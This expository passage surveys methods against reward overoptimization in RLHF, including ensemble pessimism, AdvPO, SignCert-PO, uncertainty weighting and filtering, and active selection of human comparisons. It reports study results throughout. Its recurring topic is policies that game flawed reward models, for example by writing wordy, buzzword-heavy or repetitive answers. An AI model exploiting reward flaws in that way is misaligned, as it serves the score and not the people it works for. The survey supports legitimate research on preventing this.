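Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using openly available models. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They trained ensembles of five reward models on these labels, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters per model. Models in the same ensemble differed only in the random starting weights of their output heads and in the order of the training data. Because human labellers often disagree, they ran the experiments with clean labels and again with a quarter of the labels flipped.

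They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy using either best-of-n, with n up to 12,500, or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves the policy through many small updates.

In the best-of-n tests, an ensemble raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones, compared with the average for a single reward model. Those percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensemble's choice had a higher gold score than a single model's choice on 57.8 percent of prompts under the mean, 58.3 percent under the minimum and 58.2 percent under the variance penalty. Nearly all of the gain at that point came from having five models rather than from pessimism. By then, however, the gold score had started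 to fall under the mean but not under the two pessimistic rules.

Pessimism made more difference in PPO than in best-of-n. With noisy labels and the largest reward models, the policy trained on the mean beat policies trained on single models in 56.2 percent of comparisons, and the policy trained with the variance penalty beat them in 63.1 percent. With the smallest reward models, the figures were 50.8 and 59.0 percent. The standard deviations were 3 to 4 points. Pessimism probably matters more in PPO because PPO can teach the policy to write things it almost never wrote before, whereas best-of-n can only select from what the original policy writes.

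Neither pessimistic rule stopped overoptimization in PPO by itself. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality, and the gold score remained stable when the team extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. With a single reward model, they needed a KL penalty of 0.2, and the resulting policy was considerably worse. Pessimism therefore let the policy move further from its starting point, because it replaced part of the KL penalty, which applies equally to every departure.

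When training optimized the ensemble's mean score, the variance among the members' scores almost tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. As expected, the variance penalty limited this growth, to about 20 percent with noisy labels. Validation loss, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, did not predict which members were safe to optimize against. In one ensemble, the member with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, while some members with lower losses did.

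The sample responses suggest that pessimism can reduce repetition without preventing factual errors. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO on a single reward model repeated several times that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty repeated itself less, but it placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Reward models can learn to recognize repetition, but a model with 44 million parameters probably doesn't encode the airport's location, and five such models can all be wrong without disagreeing.

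### Pessimism with fewer models

In work that first appeared in 2023, Zhai and colleagues built an ensemble from deliberately diverse LoRA adapters on one shared model, which requires fewer resources than using separate models. They used the ensemble's uncertainty as a penalty.

AdvPO (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only one reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Like the Bayesian linear head, AdvPO uses the embeddings of the reward model's training data to work out which other head weights are plausible. It then trains the policy against the plausible weights that give the policy's responses the lowest average reward.

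AdvPO thus applies one pessimistic set of weights to all responses, whereas an ensemble's lowest score for each response can come from a different member. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often, with embeddings (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the two head weights can shift by a total distance of at most ε. For either response alone, the worst shift would lower the reward by ε times the length of its embedding, or about 3.16ε. No single shift can do that to both, because changing the second weight lowers one reward and raises the other. The average reward is lowest when the first weight alone falls by ε, which lowers each reward by only ε.

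This makes AdvPO less pessimistic overall, but Ono and colleagues object that it can't distinguish reliable scores from unreliable ones. In the example, both rewards fall by the same amount, so the ranking of the two responses doesn't change, even though the second feature could easily reverse it. Ono and colleagues also report that Zhang and colleagues found the corrections too pessimistic when letting all the reward model's parameters vary instead of only the last layer's.

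### Giving uncertain responses less weight

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a newer algorithm than PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of responses, often eight, and the reward model scores them. Each response then receives an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. PPO needs a second network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group mean instead. Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

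One bad score can distort the advantages of every response in its group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives 8 points to a concise, useful answer and 20 to a wordy one full of bold text and buzzwords. The group mean is 9, so the good answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one has 1.66. The policy therefore learns to write more answers like the wordy one and fewer like the good one.

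Pan and colleagues' method multiplies each advantage by a weight that depends on how uncertain the reward is. Their reward model predicts quantiles of the human rating. A held-out set of ratings then determines how wide an interval must be to contain the true rating about 90 percent of the time. From the width, they calculate a noise variance n² for each response, and they subtract the group's average noise from the variance of its rewards to get a signal variance s². The new advantage is

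s²/(s² + n²) × (r − group mean)/s

Suppose the noise variance is 4 for the first three responses and 100 for the wordy one. The rewards have a variance of about 44, and subtracting the average noise variance of 28 gives an s² of 16. The wordy answer's weight is 0.14, and its advantage drops from 1.66 to about 0.38. But the good answer's advantage also drops, from −0.15 to −0.20. The wordy answer still raises the group mean to 9 because the weights don't affect the mean, so training still makes the good answer less likely.

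An interval can also be wide because people disagree about a response, even if the reward model has seen plenty of similar ones. The weighting would then hold the policy back on matters of taste. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, deliberately discounts an action both when value estimates disagree and when annotators do. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots with synthetic annotators, not language models. Singha also explicitly assumes that rewards are less accurate where uncertainty is higher.

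Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, concentrates on the sign of the advantage, because the sign determines whether a response becomes more or less likely. For each response, they calculate how far the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to move before the sign flipped:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here h is the response's embedding and h̄ is the average embedding of the group. Δ is small when the response's reward is close to the group's average or its embedding is unusual. The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error to guard against.

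For example, if ε = 0.25, a response with an advantage of 1.5 and an embedding 3 units from the average has a Δ of 0.5, so it keeps half its advantage. A response with an advantage of 0.4 and an embedding 4 units away has a Δ of 0.1 and a weight of −1.5, which turns its advantage into −0.6. Training makes this response less likely even though the reward model rated it above average. Ono and colleagues choose ε to reverse the sign of the advantage for a fixed share of each batch, between 10 and 50 percent in the settings they tried.

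Computing Δ requires no ensemble, no access to the reward model's training data, and almost no extra computation. Because it doesn't use that data, Δ can't take account of which comparisons people have labelled. It treats a direction in which thousands of labels have fixed the weights the same as one with no labels. Still, when Ono and colleagues added random noise to all of a reward model's parameters, responses with a larger Δ were more likely to keep their signs, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Their signs also agreed more often with the gold model's.

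### Leaving uncertain responses out

Filtering removes a response when its uncertainty exceeds a limit, so training neither directly encourages nor directly discourages that response. A pessimistic reward, by contrast, can lower an uncertain response's score below the group mean, which trains the policy to avoid it.

Filtering can also correct the group mean. Without the wordy answer in Pan and colleagues' example, the other three responses have a mean of 5.3, so the good answer's 8 points are well above average. This works only if the system removes the wordy answer before calculating the mean. If it calculated the mean first and then set the wordy answer's advantage to zero, the good answer would still have a negative advantage.

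Pan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that filtering leaves more accurate rewards. They scored their model on the half of the test cases it was most certain about, and an ordinary model on randomly selected cases. The mean squared errors were 0.383 and 1.481 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, and 0.387 and 0.611 on HelpSteer, another such dataset. Part of the difference may come from better predictions in general, because both the model and the selection of cases changed. They say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments cover only fixed datasets, and they leave tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

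Those tests matter because filtering changes what the policy trains on. If the reward model is uncertain about most answers to legal questions, a strict filter removes most of the legal training. The policy may then improve mainly on prompts that the reward model already handles well. Lou and colleagues found that the loosest of three uncertainty limits worked best. Their limits applied to a penalty rather than a filter, but the result also suggests that strict limits have drawbacks.

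### What pessimism costs

Every pessimistic rule lowers the rewards of unfamiliar responses, including excellent ones. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the minimum reward across an ensemble can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

Defenders of pessimism reply that overrating a bad response does more damage than underrating a good one, because optimization finds and repeats the overrated response, while the policy misses only one opportunity when a good response is underrated. Ahmed and colleagues concede that a pessimistic estimate might hurt in principle, but they cite theoretical and experimental work supporting the minimum when a policy has to learn from fixed data. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, both pessimistic rules matched or beat a single reward model at every KL penalty they tried.

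Ono and colleagues got less favourable results. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and to follow instructions, using Dr.GRPO and several methods meant to prevent overoptimization. The table gives the percentage of responses at the end of training that the gold model preferred to a reference answer.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
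|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO, ordinary reward | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble with penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On summaries, all four policies scored 7 to 26 points lower with the penalized ensemble than with the ordinary reward. On instructions, the ordinary reward left the policies worse than before reinforcement learning. The ensemble prevented this, but its policies finished within about a point of where they started. The penalty seems to have blocked most of the learning, both helpful and harmful.

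On summaries, the Pythia 1B policy fell from its starting point of 15.7 percent to 6.1 percent. Caution alone would have left it near where it started, so the drop looks more like overoptimization that the ensemble failed to detect. As Ono and colleagues note, Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensemble penalties fail when all members reward the same irrelevant feature.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ensembles. Ono and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and wrote their own version of AdvPO, and several of the ensemble results come from a single run. Their ensembles had three members, each smaller than the single reward model in the other runs, and the penalty used the standard deviation instead of the variance. But larger members did not help, as the Pythia 1B policy reached only 5.9 percent with three full-sized models. The methods also ranked the same for that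 policy when a language model from an unrelated family judged the summaries.

SignCert-PO scored about as well as the ordinary reward or better in every column, which suggests that a method can limit the damage without discouraging all unfamiliar responses. Its advantage was largest when the reward model had the least training data. It still needed the KL penalty, and the gold score collapsed when that penalty was very small. For Pythia 1B, stopping early would have achieved much of the same gain. The policy trained on the ordinary reward reached 55.8 percent at its best point before falling to 21.0, but finding that point requires a gold model or human judges.

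Pessimism can also leave the reward model uncertain. As the policy learns to avoid responses with uncertain rewards, it produces fewer of them, and the reward model never receives labels that would show whether they were good. In the example with five reward models, each rule's choice between A and B depends on an assumption about the fifth model's score, and only a label from a person would provide evidence about whether that score is right.

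## Which comparisons are worth a person's time?

One early approach was to ask people about the comparisons on which several reward models disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this rule to train simulated robots and Atari players. People watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, or marked the pair as tied or impossible to compare. Three reward models each learned from a different random sample of these answers. To choose new questions, the system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had all three models predict the preferred clip in each pair, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

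People gave 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, usually taking three to five seconds per label. With 700 labels, the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 labels, which took less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues also tested random questions with the same number of simulated labels, and report that on some tasks, choosing by disagreement made performance worse. They don't explain why, but they call the rule a crude approximation, and three models can't rank pairs finely. If each prediction counts as a vote, and a fraction p of the models votes for the first clip, the variance is p(1 − p), as *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes. With three models, the variance is either 0, when the vote is unanimous, or 0.22, when it is split.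 If more than a tenth of the pairs split the vote, the choice among them is arbitrary.

### Scoring a comparison

Later acquisition rules mostly use predicted probabilities instead of votes. Several of them rely on entropy, which measures how hard an answer is to predict:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, as for a fair coin, and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. In an ensemble of K members, let p_k be member k's probability that a labeller will prefer the first response, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities. Three common rules rank pairs by one of these quantities:

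- predictive entropy: H(p̄)
- variance of the predicted preference: (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)²
- expected information gain: H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

The information gain subtracts the average entropy within the members, which is the aleatoric part, and leaves the epistemic part. Two pairs of responses show why this matters:

| | Pair P | Pair Q |
|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95, 0.5 |
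| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Average entropy within members | 1 bit | 0.43 bits |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.57 bits |

Entropy sampling treats P and Q as equally good questions, so it wastes labels on true ties like the earlier pair of limericks. Either answer to P would fit all five members equally well, while an answer to Q is evidence for some members and against others. Suppose each member starts with a fifth of the weight and the labeller prefers the first response to Q. Bayes' rule multiplies each member's weight by the probability it gave to that answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The combined weight of the two members that predicted 0.95 rises from 40 to 76 percent, and that of the two that predicted 0.05 falls from 40 to 4 percent. The fifth member keeps its 20 percent because it gave both answers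 the same probability. In practice, developers retrain the ensemble instead of reweighting it, but the label is informative for the same reason.

Predictive entropy is appealing because it needs no ensemble. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, computes it from a single model's prediction, but a single prediction can't distinguish a pair like P from one like Q.

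Variance and information gain both favour Q, but they can rank other pairs differently. If two members predict 0.4 and 0.6 for one pair and 0.01 and 0.21 for another, the variance is 0.01 for both, but the information gain is about 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.09 for the second. The answer to the first pair is close to a coin toss whichever member is right, so it is weak evidence about which one is. On the second pair, a labeller who preferred the first response would nearly refute the member that predicted 0.01.

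Zero information gain doesn't prove that a pair is a tie. All five members might predict 0.5 because none has learned to compare such responses, and the rule would then skip a pair that people should label. This problem affects *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) more directly because it excludes apparent ties from training, dropping any pair for which the members' predictions have an average entropy above 0.6 nats (about 0.87 bits). This removes P and keeps Q. But it would also remove a pair with predictions of 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 (average entropy 0.91 bits), even though the members disagree about which response is better.

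Asghari and colleagues illustrate what the variance rule selects with a prompt asking for the sentiment of a remark that much of our water comes from foods such as lettuce and melons. Among 16 sampled answers, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A person's choice between the latter two answers would be more informative. But the ensemble had not yet learned from any labels, so the variance came from its random starting weights. At that stage, the rule finds responses with different embeddings, which is useful but doesn't require any evidence about human preferences.

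Thompson sampling instead draws one ensemble member at random and selects the response that member scores highest. In the earlier example, where four of the five reward models scored response B above response A and the fifth scored A higher, it would select B 80 percent of the time and A 20 percent. It never selects a response that no member ranks first, however uncertain that response's reward, so labels go to responses that might be the best. For the second response in the comparison, Singhal and colleagues choose the one whose reward difference from the first varies most across the members.

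### Covering what the labels have missed

Design-based rules choose the comparison that would most reduce the uncertainty in the reward model's parameters. They take their name from the design of experiments, where statisticians plan measurements before seeing any results. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, apply the idea to a linear reward head. For two responses to the same prompt with embeddings z and z′, they compute

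b = √((z − z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z − z′))

This is the Bayesian linear head's uncertainty formula, with the same matrix H, applied to the difference between two embeddings. The system calculates b for every pair of responses to every prompt and asks a person to compare the pair with the highest b.

Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts at random can fail even with many labels. In their example, each prompt has two responses, and the first always has a true reward α/2 higher than the second. The true reward weights are α(1/2, √3/2), which have length α. The embeddings of the two responses differ by (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where they differ by (−1/2, √3/2). If there are far more prompts than labels, random selection will probably miss this odd prompt. The best-fitting weights of length α or less are then (α, 0), which give the right order for every ordinary prompt and the wrong order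 for the odd one.

Under the design-based rule, with λ = 1 and the weighting factor w left out, every pair starts with b = 1. A single label on an ordinary prompt lowers b to 0.71 for all the ordinary prompts but only to 0.94 for the odd one, so the rule selects the odd prompt next.

This proof measures the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over N prompts, the random learner's loss in the example is only α/2N, which a developer interested in typical quality might accept. The loss matters more if the odd prompt stands for a rare but dangerous request. Das and colleagues also prove that the worst-case loss under their own rule shrinks roughly as 1/√T for T labels, so four times as many labels would roughly halve it. Their main proof relies on the Bradley-Terry model and a reward that is linear in fixed embeddings. When people label real text and training changes the embeddings, neither assumption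 holds exactly.

### Filling a batch

Labellers usually work through a batch of questions before developers retrain the reward model. If the system simply takes the highest-ranked pairs, the batch may contain many versions of the same question. For example, a pool might contain 50 rewordings of one tax question and one medical question. The embeddings of the two responses differ by (1, 0) for each tax question and by (0, 0.9) for the medical question. Before any labels, H is the identity matrix, so b is 1 for each tax pair and 0.9 for the medical pair. A batch of the two highest-ranked pairs therefore contains two tax questions. Labelling them lowers b to 0.58 for the other tax questions and leaves it at 0.9 for the medical question.

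The system does better if it updates H after each choice. Once it picks the first tax question, b drops to 0.71 for the other tax questions, so it picks the medical question next. With both in the batch, no pair in the pool has a b above 0.71. The system can update H before it gets an answer because, without w, H depends only on the embeddings. However, the practical algorithm that Das and colleagues tested computes b once per batch, takes the highest-ranked pairs, and updates H after collecting the labels.

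An ensemble's disagreement does not change until its members are retrained, so developers who use it need another way to vary the questions. *B-Pref* describes a two-step rule. The system first shortlists the pairs with the most disagreement, which keeps out pairs that the models can already settle. To limit near-duplicates, it then picks centre points from the shortlist, which are pairs spread out so that the remaining ones lie close to a chosen pair.

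Asghari and colleagues get some diversity by construction. Their batches contain 64 different prompts, and the system asks about one pair of responses to each. But this means that it asks about every prompt, including those on which the ensemble agrees, and they leave the selection of prompts to future work. Singhal and colleagues select prompts by vote entropy. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, every ensemble member votes for the one it scores highest, and the system computes

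−Σ v log v

where v is each response's share of the vote. A unanimous vote gives 0, and a 4–1 split gives 0.50 nats. The system then divides the batch into a high and a low group at the point that best separates the groups' means, and asks for labels only on the high group. Because this cut-off is relative, there is nearly always a high group, even if the members disagree very little about any prompt in the batch. Vote entropy can also be high when several of the best responses are near-copies and the members split their votes among them, although a label would make little difference to the policy.

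### Labels that leave the policy unchanged

A label can make a reward model more accurate without improving the policy. If a reward model gives one response 9 points and two others about 2, learning which of the weaker two is better won't change which response the policy should write. Unlike the formulas for entropy, variance, information gain and b, the value of information accounts for this, because it measures how much an answer would improve the policy. Christiano and colleagues called it the ideal criterion and left it to future work. Estimating it takes a lot of computation, since in principle it requires retraining the policy for each possible answer to each candidate question.

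Optimism uses fewer resources to direct labels towards responses that could improve the policy. The system assumes that uncertain responses are as good as the evidence allows, trains the policy to write them, and asks people about the results. The policy keeps writing the responses that turn out to be good, and labels lower the rewards of the others. Optimism has strong theoretical support in ordinary reinforcement learning, where each action returns its own reward. Comparisons return only differences in reward, and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that this can make optimism fail.

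They analyse VPO, an optimistic algorithm that repeats two steps. It collects a comparison between two responses from the current policy, then chooses a reward function that fits the labels and assigns a high reward to the best possible policy. Because adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change how well they fit the labels, VPO measures the best policy's reward relative to that of a fixed baseline policy.

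In their example, response X has a true reward of 1, while Y and Z have 0. Suppose the baseline policy always generates X. As long as no label involves X, the data are consistent with Y and Z being much better than X, so the optimistic reward function scores them much higher. The policy then generates Y and Z almost exclusively, and people compare Y with Z. These comparisons improve the reward model's estimate of the difference between Y and Z but provide no evidence about X, so the policy still rarely generates X, the best response.

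Li and Yan show that this can last for a very long time. Let r_max be the largest reward the model allows and β the weight of the KL penalty. With probability at least 4/(9e), or about 16 percent, the policy's score stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable score from the second round until round e^(r_max/β)/2. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 240 million rounds. Making the algorithm more or less optimistic doesn't help.

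Li and Yan prove that the obvious correction, comparing each new response with one from the fixed baseline, can fail too. Two other algorithms, XPO and SELM, can be understood as making this comparison, with the reference model as the baseline. If the reference model nearly always writes poor responses, the new response nearly always wins, and people rarely compare good responses with each other. The guaranteed loss in this second example is only 0.01 and occurs with probability at least 1/64, but it too can persist for exponentially many rounds.

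The proposed remedy is to update the baseline during training. In each round, the system compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and it measures optimism relative to the latest policy. In the first example, a policy that writes Y and Z becomes the baseline. X is now the uncertain alternative, so the optimistic policy tries X, and a person compares it with Y or Z. The baseline improves along with the policy, and this avoids the one-sided comparisons in the second example.

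Li and Yan show that regret, the total loss over T rounds, grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) under an assumption about how far human preferences differ from the reference model. For β = 0.02, the exponent is 0.505, so the average loss per round falls roughly as 1/√T. The proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and the general bound also includes the square of the number of responses. There are 10³⁰ possible ten-word answers from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, so a developer can't use the bound to work out how many labels to buy. The examples still show a design mistake that could occur with language models: steering the policy towards one kind of uncertainty and then asking about another.

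Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, choose comparisons mainly by what the trained policy does. They train a policy on a human-written reward function, then ask people to compare the policy's behaviour with that of a trusted reference policy. They use the labels to train a correction to the reward function, and repeat the process. They argue that correcting a few overrated actions is often enough, because a reward function can be wrong in many places that the policy never visits. These comparisons can also expose errors where the reward model is confident, which an uncertainty-based rule would miss.

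The method uses a fixed reference policy, which Li and Yan warn against. To reduce this risk, a variant switches to optimistic exploration when other policies that might still be the best differ much more in directions that remain uncertain given the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated decision problems known for reward hacking, not on language models.

### Seeking uncertain responses while penalizing them

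Researchers use disagreement within an ensemble of reward models in ways that seem contradictory. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) cites work that penalizes responses on which an ensemble disagrees, work that selects them for labelling, and work that rewards a policy for producing them. The first two uses are compatible because labelling an uncertain response is less risky than reinforcing it. If the response turns out to be bad, labelling it uses one label and teaches the reward model something, while reinforcing it without a label makes the policy produce more responses like it.

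One ensemble can therefore supply both the pessimistic reward of Hahami and colleagues and its optimistic counterpart, β log E[e^(r/β)]. For the earlier responses A and B, with β = 1, the results are:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Optimistic reward | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3.00 | 3.78 | 0.58 |

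The optimistic reward ranks B first for labelling, and the pessimistic reward trains the policy towards A in the meantime. If people prefer B and similar responses, retraining should raise the fifth model's score for B. If that score rose to 3, B's pessimistic reward would be 3.70, and training would favour B. If people prefer A, retraining should lower the other four models' scores for B, and the policy will have avoided a bad response.

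Asghari and colleagues use their ensemble only to choose the questions, and they update the policy with the main head's score, without any pessimism. Singhal and colleagues train the policy on people's answers where the ensemble disagrees. Elsewhere, they train it on the ensemble's own prediction for the pair on which its average prediction is most confident. They never train the reward model on those predictions, because it would learn from its own mistakes.

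Separating the decisions doesn't solve the whole problem, because the system can only query humans about responses that the policy generates, and pessimism makes uncertain ones rare. Sampling candidates more randomly helps a little. Asghari and colleagues draw each token (a word or part of a word) from the policy's five most probable options when they collect candidates for labelling, but always take the most probable one when they evaluate the policy. This adds variety only among continuations that already have fairly high probability under the policy.

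An exploration bonus goes further by paying the policy to produce uncertain behaviour. The idea predates its use with human preferences. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) trained several models to predict what would happen next in an environment and rewarded an agent for going where their predictions differed. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, measure disagreement between reward models instead. An unfamiliar movement earns no bonus if the reward models already agree that it is worthless. The total reward is

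r_total = mean + β_t × standard deviation

where β_t starts at 0.05 and decays exponentially during training. An ensemble of three reward models supplies both terms, and the system also uses their disagreement to choose which pairs of clips to label. The bonus leads the robot to produce behaviour about which labels are informative, and it shrinks as the labels bring the models into agreement.

In tests with simulated robot arms, Liang and colleagues found that the bonus matched or improved the final success rate on every task. With 500 labels, success at closing a door rose from 80 to 100 percent. With 5,000 labels, success at unlocking a door rose from 66 to 80 percent, but the standard deviation across five runs was about 40 points, so the gain could be due to chance. On a door-opening task, the learned reward was also closer to the true reward.

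These conditions favoured optimism. A program that knew the true reward gave perfectly consistent labels, and the reward models could only give scores between −1 and 1, which kept the bonus below 0.05. A language model can produce far more kinds of unusual output. If reward models disagree most about garbled text, a large bonus would train the policy to write garbled text, and people would spend their time confirming that it is bad. The KL penalty would limit this, but it would also limit useful exploration.

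An uncertainty bonus also works only if someone is available to answer the queries. Without new labels, it pushes the policy towards responses whose rewards are least reliable, which is what pessimism is meant to prevent. *UBP2* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning from preferences, accounts for this by exploring optimistically while labels are available and switching to an ordinary learned policy once the label budget runs out.

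## Does asking about uncertain cases beat asking at random?

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty has saved many labels in some experiments and none in others. The alternative is to pick comparisons at random, ask for labels and train on the answers. Random choice needs no uncertainty estimates and covers the whole range of prompts. But labeling takes so much time that even a modest saving is worthwhile. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work.

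### No gain on human-labelled summaries

Gleave and Irving used an existing dataset in which people had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The 92,858 training comparisons already had labels, but the system received a label only when it queried that comparison.

The main experiment used copies of one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. The team gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, then fine-tuned the whole network. To make the copies differ more, the team trained each one on its own random half of the comparisons.

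At every step, the system drew 16 comparisons from the pool and chose one to label. The team tested four ways of choosing:

- at random
- the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 0.5
- the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most
- the comparison with the highest reward according to one randomly drawn member (Thompson sampling)

After 4,096 labels, none of the three uncertainty-based rules had produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice. The result was the same after 1,024 labels and in tests on summaries of news articles.

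The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so the team checked whether disagreement among its members predicted its errors. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, treated its preference probability for each pair as correct, and measured how far a new ensemble's prediction was from it. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and rose to at most 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explains only about 13 percent of the variation in error, so many of the pairs that the ensemble got badly wrong did not have high disagreement.

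Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. A reward model can learn from relatively few labels because it stays close to what the language model learned in pretraining. But if every member stays close to the same starting point, they will tend to agree even when they are wrong. Gleave and Irving suggested building ensembles from separately pretrained language models, or using thousands of members, but tested neither.

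The experiment may also have understated how much selection can help. The system could choose only among existing pairs of summaries, and newly written pairs might have been more informative. The four rules also had little room to differ, because a reward model of this size trained on all 92,858 comparisons agreed with people on only about 62 percent of the test comparisons, about 12 percentage points better than guessing.

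### Choosing data for DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced earlier as a way to train a policy without a separate reward model, makes it possible to test selection with less machinery. If β is the constant in the KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the usual training objective is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model and Z makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

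r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another. DPO can therefore use r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as an implicit reward and train the policy directly on comparisons. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For example, let β be 0.1, and suppose the policy makes the preferred response twice as likely as the reference model does and the rejected one half as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.07 and −0.07, the predicted preference probability is 0.53, and the loss is 0.63. Further training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

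Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, ran a small pilot that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model over three rounds of DPO. One version trained on prompts for which an ensemble of AI judges disagreed strongly about the responses, and another on the same number of randomly chosen prompts. They repeated this with three random seeds and scored the results with a separate judge on 120 prompts.

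The version trained on disagreements scored higher in all three pairs of runs, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average difference was 0.023, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the true effect could be a benefit, a loss or nothing. The two-sided p-value was 0.25, the lowest this type of test can give with three pairs, so even a large and consistent benefit would not have counted as significant.

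The pilot also used no human labels. Its labels were the average scores of the same judges whose disagreement selected the prompts. When two judges disagree, their average can't show which one was right, but a person's label would be evidence. The pilot therefore tests whether disputed prompts make better training data, not whether people should label them. Afrin and Shihab add that disputed prompts may be longer or harder than random ones, and they did not run the matched comparisons needed to rule this out.

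In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) report that selecting data for DPO improved the win rate by an average of 1 to 6 percent over random selection. They used models of about 1 billion parameters, and GPT-4 provided the labels. Their combined method first keeps the prompts with the highest predictive entropy, where the policy spreads its probability over many responses. It then generates a pair of responses to each prompt and requests labels for the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

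The second step favours pairs about which the implicit reward is confident, so the method does not simply select uncertain cases. Later work sometimes describes it differently. For example, *CoAct* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, describes it as selecting the pairs with the lowest certainty.

Muldrew and colleagues chose confident pairs because DPO makes the largest changes when the implicit reward is confidently wrong. The size of each update is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. If the difference in implicit reward is 2, that probability is 0.88 when the labeller contradicts the model and 0.12 when the labeller agrees. For a pair with equal rewards, it is 0.5 either way. A well-calibrated model would be wrong about the confident pair only 12 percent of the time, so that pair's average would be 0.21. The confident pair produces a larger average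 update than the tie only if labellers contradict such predictions more than half the time.

This could happen early in training, the period Muldrew and colleagues had in mind. Responses with very different rewards may also differ more in content, so the policy may learn more from them, but the size of the update alone is not a strong argument for the rule.

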